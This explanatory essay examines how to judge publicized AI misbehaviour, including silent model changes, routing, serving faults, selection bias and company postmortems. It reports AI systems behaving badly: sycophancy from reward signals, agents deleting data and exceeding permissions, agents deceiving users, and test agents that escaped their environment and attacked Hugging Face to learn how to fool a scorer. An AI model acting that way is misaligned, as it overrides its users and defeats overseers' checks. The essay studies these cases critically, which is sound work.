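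Changes like this are fairly common even behind model names that look fixed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the API reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages from two periods and calculated how often randomly shuffling the samples would produce as large a gap. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, at rates of 0.8 to 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, depending on the provider.

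The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different hardware. It also needs an API that reports token probabilities, and most don't. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by searching for inputs on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely output. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model can switch which token it outputs, so an outsider can detect the change from the replies alone.

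An A/B test is harder to detect from outside because the old and new versions run at the same time. Suppose a company gives an experimental version to 5% of accounts, one of those users posts a threat made by the chatbot, and 20 other people try to reproduce it. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 has the experimental version. In that case they would only be testing the ordinary version, however many times they tried, and many observers would decide that the original post was fake. The user who posted it might see the threat recur day after day and make the opposite mistake of thinking it was a stable trait of the product, when 95% of users had never seen it.

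### Routers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT referred to a group of models and a router, which is software that decides which model will answer a message. Fortune (2025) listed the models described in OpenAI's documentation: a main model, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, a smaller and faster version of each, and a "pro" version of the reasoning model.

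GPT-5's router failed on launch day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Presumably, hard questions were not reaching the reasoning model. A foolish reply that day may therefore have reflected the router's failure rather than the ability of the new models. Even when the router works, heavy users can get a different model without asking for one. The Decoder reported that after 3,000 messages in a week, ChatGPT switched people from the reasoning model to its smaller version.

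Routing of emotional conversations matters more for publicized episodes, because people tend to share those conversations. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, after complaints from people who had chosen GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, described a broader system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the product might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied message by message.

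So a screenshot headed "GPT-4o" could contain nine replies from GPT-4o and a tenth, the cold one that upset the user, from a different model. A reader might think that GPT-4o had suddenly changed its attitude, or that its training had made it callous about grief. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But that question is a new message, so the model that answers it may not be the one that wrote the disputed reply. Researchers can't easily check either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can test this routing at scale through the API.

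Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect whether a trait shows up in its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, even a training set that was three-quarters harmful produced no detectable shift in the model's answers compared with training on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. The result may not carry over to ChatGPT, because Kaplan used a small model and deliberately corrupted it. But it means that two people can test the same checkpoint and disagree in good faith about its character because one had reasoning on and the other had it off.

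### Reduced precision and substituted models

A provider can run a model more cheaply by storing its weights with fewer digits, called quantization. This rounding slightly changes the probability of every token. Users would see the same model name and similar prose, perhaps with more mistakes, which they could easily attribute to the original model.

With an open model, outsiders can check for this because the developer has published the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did so for four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. For one of their tests they took 25 fragments of Wikipedia, had each company's endpoint continue every fragment about ten times, and did the same with Meta's published weights. They then counted the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment had the same character:

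distance = average agreement within Meta's sample + average agreement within the company's sample − 2 × average agreement between the two samples

If both samples come from the same model, continuations should agree about as often across the samples as within them, so the distance between them should be near zero. Of the 31 endpoints, 11 were too far from Meta's weights to be reasonably explained by chance. The threshold was strict enough that chance alone would be expected to flag fewer than one endpoint.

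Some gaps were surprisingly large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's by about as much as Meta's differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its continuations were unusually similar to one another, which could also come from a setting that reduces randomness. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since Together.ai passed throughout while openly saying that it used quantization. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai.) Only one other provider had disclosed any change that would affect the output.

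Some services may not be running the model they name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services and 187 research papers that had used them. They tested 24 endpoints at three services by fingerprinting, which means sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

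On safety tests, the resold models sometimes scored as less harmful than the official ones and sometimes as almost twice as harmful. A shocking or reassuring reply from "Gemini" in a cheap third-party app may therefore be no evidence about Gemini. Zhang's team says that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but can't prove it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also cites earlier work in which fingerprinting methods failed to detect quantized substitutes. To avoid detection, a provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests, a tactic examined in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

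### Serving faults

Sometimes a company deploys the right model but the systems running it are faulty. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed this to three overlapping faults. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, at the end of August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

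The faults affected different models on different dates. According to the company's status notices, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), the trouble lasted 56.5 hours for the two Opus models and almost a month for Sonnet 4. The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. One user could therefore repeatedly get bad answers while a colleague using the same model saw nothing wrong.

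If Anthropic's postmortem is right, the model had not been retrained when stray Thai characters appeared in its answers, and the same checkpoint would have behaved normally on a server that was working properly. Users could easily have blamed badly filtered training text, but many suspected instead that Anthropic was quietly saving money. The company replied that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", though outsiders couldn't check that.

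Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
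- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn until 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

In the second of these, the software was deleting the model's record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw an agent that forgot what it was doing, repeated itself and chose odd tools, which is easy to mistake for the limits of a weak model. Developers who used the same models through the API were not affected. Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, the overall effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

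Two unrelated experiments initially kept Anthropic's staff from reproducing the problem. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Even with full access to the code and logs, the company took more than a week to find the cause. This is a good reason not to dismiss a user's report just because a few outsiders tried the same thing and got a normal answer.

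### Replaying the prompt a week later

When an alarming exchange spreads, people often paste the same prompt into the same product. If someone does this 20 times a week later, they might get 20 harmless replies. If the original came from a lasting tendency that shows up in 2% of replies, the chance of this result is 67%. If it came from a serving fault that engineers have since repaired, the chance is close to 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.67, or 1.5 in favour of the fault, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If there is also an even chance that the company has since removed the tendency by updating the model, the ratio falls to 1.2.

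A successful replay is better evidence, since it shows that the product can now produce such a reply, but it is still weak evidence about the original. The new reply may come from a later checkpoint that produces such replies for a different reason, or the router may have sent the prompt to a different model this time. If the same person replays the prompt on the same account, an A/B test could make the result recur even if it isn't typical of the product. Replaying the prompt through the API avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out the router and most of the product, which may have caused the original reply.

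If each reply in a shared conversation were labelled with the dated checkpoint that produced it, readers could tell whether two people had used the same version and whether a router had switched models partway through. An investigator could then repeat the prompt on that checkpoint, if the company still offered it.

But such an identifier specifies only the weights. During the 2025 faults, replies from broken and working servers would have carried the same Sonnet 4 checkpoint name. The three changes to Claude Code would not have altered the identifier either, because they affected the reasoning setting, the conversation history and the system prompt. To cover those cases, the company would also have to record the settings, the full context, the numerical precision and the server software. Readers would also have to trust the label, and the labels supplied by Zhang's resellers were already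 often wrong.

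## Why did this episode become public, and how common is the behaviour?

If every reply had a reliable label, readers would know which checkpoint wrote a threat, but not how often that checkpoint writes threats. A popular chatbot has billions of conversations, and the few that reach anyone besides the user are far from typical. People still tend to assume that a behaviour they have seen in the news is fairly common.

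### From one user's screen to the news

The selection starts before the chatbot misbehaves, because some users try to make it misbehave. If one user in 1,000 sets out to provoke a chatbot, and is 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to get a threat, those users will receive about half of all the threats. Even an enormous log can be unrepresentative, because the type of service also affects who uses it. *WildChat* (2024) presents a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations, collected through a chatbot that people could use anonymously, and acknowledges that this may have attracted more toxic conversations.

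The user then has to decide that a reply is worth posting. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed screenshots of chatbot conversations from Reddit and warned that they over-represent "extreme or boundary-pushing exchanges". *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset built from public share links, warns of the opposite bias, since people who share a link probably choose conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. Neither study measured its own bias, but both could be right, because people may well send links to pass on useful answers and post screenshots to shock others.

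Posters are also a small share of users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, after removing very short posts and those that hardly anyone had answered. By the end of the period it covers, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, roughly 9,000 for every poster in the dataset. Earlier research found that Reddit users skew young, male, white and educated.

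People are also more likely to post about a chatbot that threatens them than about one that flatters them into a delusion, because in the second case they may not realise that anything is wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a clear potential to distort the user's beliefs got a larger share of thumbs up than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A harmful behaviour could therefore be common but rarely make the news, because the people it harms are pleased with it.

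Some incidents get far more attention than others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied AI incidents on X and found 895 posts with credible evidence of misconduct. Of these, 112 were about one incident, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails. The next most discussed incident, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory, got 11 posts, and most incidents got one. Someone scrolling through X could easily have concluded that agents delete emails far more often than files, when people had just repeated the email story more often.

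Journalists then choose among the incidents that have already attracted attention. Shaffer Shane's team argues that databases compiled from news reports favour incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a person, or cause measurable harm such as a death. The team found only a small fraction of its own incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Different standards for what counts as an incident may explain some of the gap, but most of the team's incidents were technical mishaps that a newspaper would have little reason to cover.

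### What a public case reveals about the rate

The effect of all this selection is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Let N be the number of conversations, p the rate at which the behaviour occurs, and s the chance that an occurrence becomes public. Each conversation then has a chance of p × s of producing a public case. The chance that none of them does is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself N times, which is very close to e^(−Nps) when ps is small. So:

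chance of at least one public case ≈ 1 − e^(−Nps)

Suppose a chatbot has 3 billion conversations in a month, and one in every 1,000 occurrences of the behaviour becomes public. Both numbers are invented, but the first is realistic for a large product.

| Rate of the behaviour | Expected public cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 95% |
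| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | Almost 100% |

If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a public case is practically certain. If it occurs once in a million, a public case is still 95% likely. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the screenshot should now give the higher rate a 51% chance of being right.

The result would be very different if an investigator had drawn one conversation at random and found the same threat in it, even word for word. That finding is 100 times as probable at the higher rate, so the likelihood ratio is 100, and even odds become a 99% probability of the higher rate. But a random conversation will almost never contain the threat, so in practice the investigator needs a very large sample.

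A public case does count against claims that the behaviour is extremely rare. It is about 32 times as probable at a rate of 1 in a million as at 1 in 100 million, so it would cast doubt on a company's promise of the lower rate. A month without a public case would be even more informative, because it has a 5% chance at 1 in a million and essentially no chance at 1 in 10,000. But this reasoning works only for behaviour that users notice and want to expose. If the chatbot's victims enjoy the conversation, s may be close to zero, and the absence of a public case is then only weak evidence that the behaviour is rare.

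Counting public cases would distinguish a rate that produces three from one that produces 300, but only if s, the chance that an episode becomes public, stays the same. It probably doesn't, because the two-hundredth threat from a chatbot is less newsworthy than the first. If people lost interest in the more common behaviour and its s fell to 1 in 100,000, both rates would yield three cases. Publicity can also increase the number of cases by prompting thousands of people to try the same trick. The formula assumes that cases occur independently, which is reasonable for the first case but doubtful for the rest.

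By the same arithmetic, a company can test a model carefully and still be embarrassed in its first week. If it tries 10,000 typical conversations before the launch, it has a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for predicting such rare behaviours from a limited number of test queries. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

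The rate of the behaviour, p, is an average over very different queries. A rate of 1 in a million might mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk, or that one user in a million types a prompt that nearly always triggers the threat. In the second case, anyone who copies the published prompt will get the threat at once and may conclude that the model does this all the time.

### Counting incidents on X

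The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to collect such episodes in bulk. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. Each post also had to contain at least one of more than 1,000 terms suggesting misconduct or alarm, including "sabotage", "terrifying", "Skynet" and a skull emoji, so the search was more likely to find posts by users who were already upset.

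| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 or higher out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

To score 5, an incident needed a screenshot or transcript with clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and scheming or something like it had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence could still be partial, or the behaviour minor. Opus had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt and to mark down jokes, jailbreaks and plain hallucinations. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. If Opus scored every incident one point too high, the total would fall to 182.

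To check the scoring, the researchers had two experts and nine language models score 52 posts, with each model scoring every post three times. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus and their consensus. The higher figure is weak evidence that Opus scores better than a human, because the average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's and therefore easier to agree with. The team also chose Opus because it did best on these same posts, which tends to overstate how well it would do on others.

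A larger problem is that the 52 posts were hand-picked to include examples of every behaviour the team was interested in. In the real stream of posts, Opus gave a qualifying score to only about one in 200. If it had wrongly passed one in 400 of the posts that should have failed, more than 450 of the 895 qualifying posts would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could not detect an error that rare. The experts also had only the material Opus was given. Their agreement shows that a post looked like scheming to all of them, but the screenshot could still be a forgery or leave out the user's instructions.

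Software merged duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording, then combining groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The team then reviewed every group of three or more posts. It calls this review manual, but its software list gives Opus as the tool. The review split a group of five posts about Replit, an AI coding tool, into five incidents. According to the study's own descriptions, one post was a round-up of several cases and two were later reports of incidents already in the group. One of those incidents, the deletion of a company's database, appears to have been covered by Fortune in July 2025, before the study period began. A few errors like this hardly matter in a total of 698, but they show that the study counts incidents by when people posted about them, which may be long after they happened.

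### Did AI systems misbehave more?

In the study's most widely quoted finding, Shaffer Shane's team counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

The comparison rules out one explanation, that people were simply posting more about scheming. In that case the share of posts with credible evidence would have stayed at 0.2%, but it tripled to 0.6%. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. The researchers estimated growth of about 47% a month, and the upward trend remained after they adjusted for the volume of posts. But they couldn't adjust for how much people were using AI agents, because they didn't have that figure. The monthly count is a product of three things:

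incidents = tasks given to AI × rate of misbehaviour per task × chance that a case becomes a qualifying post

If the number of tasks tripled and the chance of a qualifying post rose by 63%, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if every model misbehaved as often as before. Both changes are plausible. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and the big developers released a series of models for agents and coding during the study period.

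A shift from chatbots to agents would also raise the share of posts that qualify, because more of the complaints would come with strong evidence. When a chatbot says something sinister, role-play or hallucination is often an adequate explanation, and the rubric penalized such posts. When an agent deletes a folder after its user has told it not to, the log is much harder to explain away.

Publicity may also have contributed. The final month began on 9 February 2026, and by the 12th people on X were posting about MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Merging duplicates removes repeated accounts of that attack, but not a new report from a user who had shrugged off something similar in December and now realized people would be interested.

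The researchers acknowledge that the rise could come from wider deployment of agents, heavier use or changes in reporting. They also say their method can't reliably track a model's propensity to scheme over time, because that would require knowing how many times it could have schemed but didn't. They expect that many incidents go unreported, since some users don't recognize them and many professionals can't share their employer's transcripts. The count is therefore probably far below the true total. Its rise almost certainly reflects more use of agents to some extent, and may or may not also reflect worse behaviour.

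Bordoloi, a columnist for the Indian technology site Sify, made some of the same objections more bluntly. He pointed out that the posts were already "skewed towards the weird and concerning". He rounded the number that passed the first screening to 180,000, calculated that the 698 incidents were about 0.39% of them, and inferred that AI systems do not scheme the other 99.61% of the time. That inference is mistaken because the 180,000 are posts on X rather than a sample of conversations, and a stricter first screening would have changed the percentage.

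As a remedy, he suggests taking a random sample of ordinary chats from about 100 users. Random sampling is the right approach, but this sample is much too small. If each user had 300 conversations, it would contain 30,000. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about three times, but one that occurs once in a million would have a 97% chance of not appearing.

Bordoloi also objected to the word "scheming", which he thinks implies an intention that language models don't have. An agent that deletes files may have misread the instruction or lost track of it. According to the study, the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and scheming is hard to establish in any individual incident. Bordoloi went further and said that all 698 cases could be failures of capability or permissions, but he hadn't investigated them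 either.

The dispute is sharpest over MJ Rathbun's attack, the only incident that scored 8. According to the study, further investigation appears to favour strategic misalignment over malicious prompting. Bordoloi replied that the operator might have ordered the post, and Shambaugh himself put the chance of that at 20%. If the best-documented case in the collection is still open to that doubt, the 516 incidents that scored 5 are better treated as leads than as findings. They do support the more modest claim that agents sometimes delete data or exceed their permissions in ordinary use, since one authentic case would prove it.

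### METR's catalogue

Researchers can also collect cases from people who have the full records, instead of searching social media. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, does this in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR grades the incidents on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its task. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, does part of the grading.

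Of the 44 cases, METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do, 24 come from public documents, and two come from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose its 18 from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, keeping those that seemed most interesting after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". Nobody could work out from the catalogue how often agents cheat, and METR doesn't try to.

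Comparing companies by their number of entries would be just as wrong. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. The public entries mainly reflect which company had described its incidents in enough detail to include, so ranking developers this way would make Anthropic's misconduct look far worse than everyone else's.

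Selection also affects METR's most reassuring finding. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an incident in which the agent did erase the evidence would have been much less likely to get into the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. It has called on AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

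### Rates from ordinary conversations

Measuring how common a behaviour is requires a sample of conversations chosen without regard to whether anything interesting happened in them. Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million random conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 and looked for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or commit to actions that don't fit their values. A small model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intentions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

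| Severe potential for | Rate |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The first matches the 0.076% in the paper and corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample, so chance error is small (about 6% either way). The two documents agree less well on the rates for particular topics. The paper says that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, while the summary's description of the same chart gives about 9.5%, and neither explains the difference.

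Classification error is probably a bigger concern than chance. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, and moderate cases of reality distortion were about five times as common as severe ones, so reclassifying a fifth of the moderate cases as severe would roughly double the severe rate. The first screening also lost a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

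Anthropic controlled the sample, and two of the paper's four authors work there. Outsiders can't draw another sample from the same logs, though Sharma's team has published its prompts so other companies can repeat the analysis on their own logs. The rates also describe one product during one week. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rest used other models, so the figures don't describe any single checkpoint, let alone other companies' chatbots.

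Even with those limits, a measured rate allows a calculation that a collection of screenshots can't. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate that 76,000 a day have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. If one in 1,000 of those became public, there would be 76 new examples every day. Someone who saw one of them would be wrong to call it a freak accident, but also wrong to conclude that Claude usually does this, since more than 99.9% of conversations had no such severe problem. The study didn't measure deleted files or threats, so these rates can't be applied to them.

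Sharma's team also examined whether the problem was growing. They could not use a random sample for this because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, around the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out.

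The increase built up over several months instead of jumping when the new models were released, so the models may not explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic adds that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about those may have declined, making troubling conversations a larger share of the sample. The company had the full text of every conversation and knew which model had produced it, but still couldn't separate these explanations in a sample that users had selected.

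## Can the explanations given afterwards be trusted?

Outsiders can rarely work out for themselves why a chatbot misbehaved, so most rely on an explanation from the company that built it, and some also ask the chatbot. The company knows far more than anyone else about the cause but has interests to protect, and the chatbot may have no way of knowing why it acted as it did.

### Reasons to shade an account, and reasons not to

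A frank explanation can harm the company that gives it. Lawyers can quote it in court, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Competitors can learn from a detailed description of training. A company would also much rather blame a line in a system prompt, which an engineer can delete in minutes, than the model, which may take weeks to retrain and may share the flaw with the company's other products.

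But developers also have reasons to be accurate. Software engineers have a long tradition of publishing honest postmortems after an outage, and customers want to know whether a fault will come back. A false account may also be exposed, because users extract system prompts, employees talk to reporters, and other affected companies keep their own logs. Microsoft, for example, denied having tested GPT-4 in India and later confirmed that it had. Still, the developer usually has the only complete records, which makes it the party best able to explain what happened and the least likely to be caught if its explanation is wrong.

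How much an explanation is worth depends on how often the company would give it if it were false. Suppose that when the prompt is at fault, a company blames the prompt 95% of the time and the training 5% of the time. When the training is at fault, it admits this 40% of the time and blames the prompt in the other 60%. A statement blaming the prompt then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 60, or about 1.6, in favour of the prompt. A statement blaming the training has a ratio of 40 to 5, or 8, in favour of the training. I.e. an admission against the company's interest can be much stronger evidence than a convenient explanation, even from the same company. (The percentages are invented.)

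An explanation is also more credible if the company names a change that outsiders can inspect, as xAI did when it published three lines of Grok's instructions. It also helps if the company publicly predicts what will happen after the fix, or lets someone independent check its account against the records.

### OpenAI's two posts about GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained right away that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about a day.

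The earliest explanation came from an OpenAI employee, who announced that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. Willison compared leaked copies of this system prompt from before and after the fix. The old one included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", which is much like the line about tone that xAI later blamed, in July. Willison described the old prompt as the cause of the sycophancy. But the newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had also changed the model's weights, and neither of the company's two official posts named the prompt as a cause.

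The first of those posts, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not explain how the update got through testing. Willison called this post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one that followed on 2 May, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem.

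In the May post, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented scores show how this could happen even if neither signal is broken. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training will make answers like it more common.

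OpenAI worded this explanation cautiously, calling it an "early assessment" and saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Others soon repeated the explanation with less caution. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quoted the sentence about the weakened signal without its opening "we believe", and presented the episode as an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the feedback it gets in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI's teams had "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Their interviews with more than 40 current and former employees may have given them grounds for the firmer wording, but OpenAI had not published any.

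The interviews also allow a comparison with what the company had said about its testing:

| | April post | May post | Employees' accounts to the Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | No mention | Some felt that the model was "slightly off" | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to over-the-top validation |
| What the A/B test showed | No mention | Users seemed to like the update | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
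| Why OpenAI released it | No mention | It put users' positive signals above the testers' doubts | Performance metrics won |
| What users got afterwards | An earlier version with "more balanced behavior" | The same | A late-March version that was also sycophantic |

The May post is most credible where it embarrassed OpenAI, because the company had little reason to invent those details. OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before a launch, that it had overruled some of its expert testers, and that this was "the wrong call".

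A company that admits to an embarrassing mistake may still leave out more embarrassing details. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, yet three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but someone who read only OpenAI's May post would think the testers had little more than a vague feeling that something was wrong.

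The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the explanation. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. Restoring it may well have removed the worst of the sycophancy, but it should have removed all of it if the April changes were the cause. If the new reward signal first appeared in April, it explains at most an increase in sycophancy, and something older must explain the rest. The date of the signal is also a little unclear. In April OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and Willison was surprised that they seemed to be new to training.

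Outsiders could not determine what had caused the change. They could count flattering replies before and after the update, but that would show only that the model had changed. To test the cause, someone would have to train the same model with and without the new signal, and OpenAI published no such comparison, nor any figures from its A/B test. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI but was by then an outsider too, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the fix had worked.

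### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to find out. It published a 37-page report in August, together with a 91-page analysis by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two.

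The outside review by METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most news reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but the reviewers found that the agents already had a way to produce answers. This explanation is less flattering to OpenAI's models, and the reviewers had read roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

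But the review was narrow. In a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), METR said that three researchers had worked at OpenAI for six days in total, mostly on the events of a single week, and that earlier incidents during training were out of scope. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned beforehand, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), that the review would not be a root-cause investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has said that such an investigation would require independent researchers to run the models themselves, search the training data and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see what changed. The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did that week but much weaker evidence about what in their training made them do it.

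OpenAI's report also omits the prompt that the company gave the agents. The test comes with standard templates, which a company can use as they are or rewrite. Without the actual wording, a reader can't tell how much the instructions contributed.

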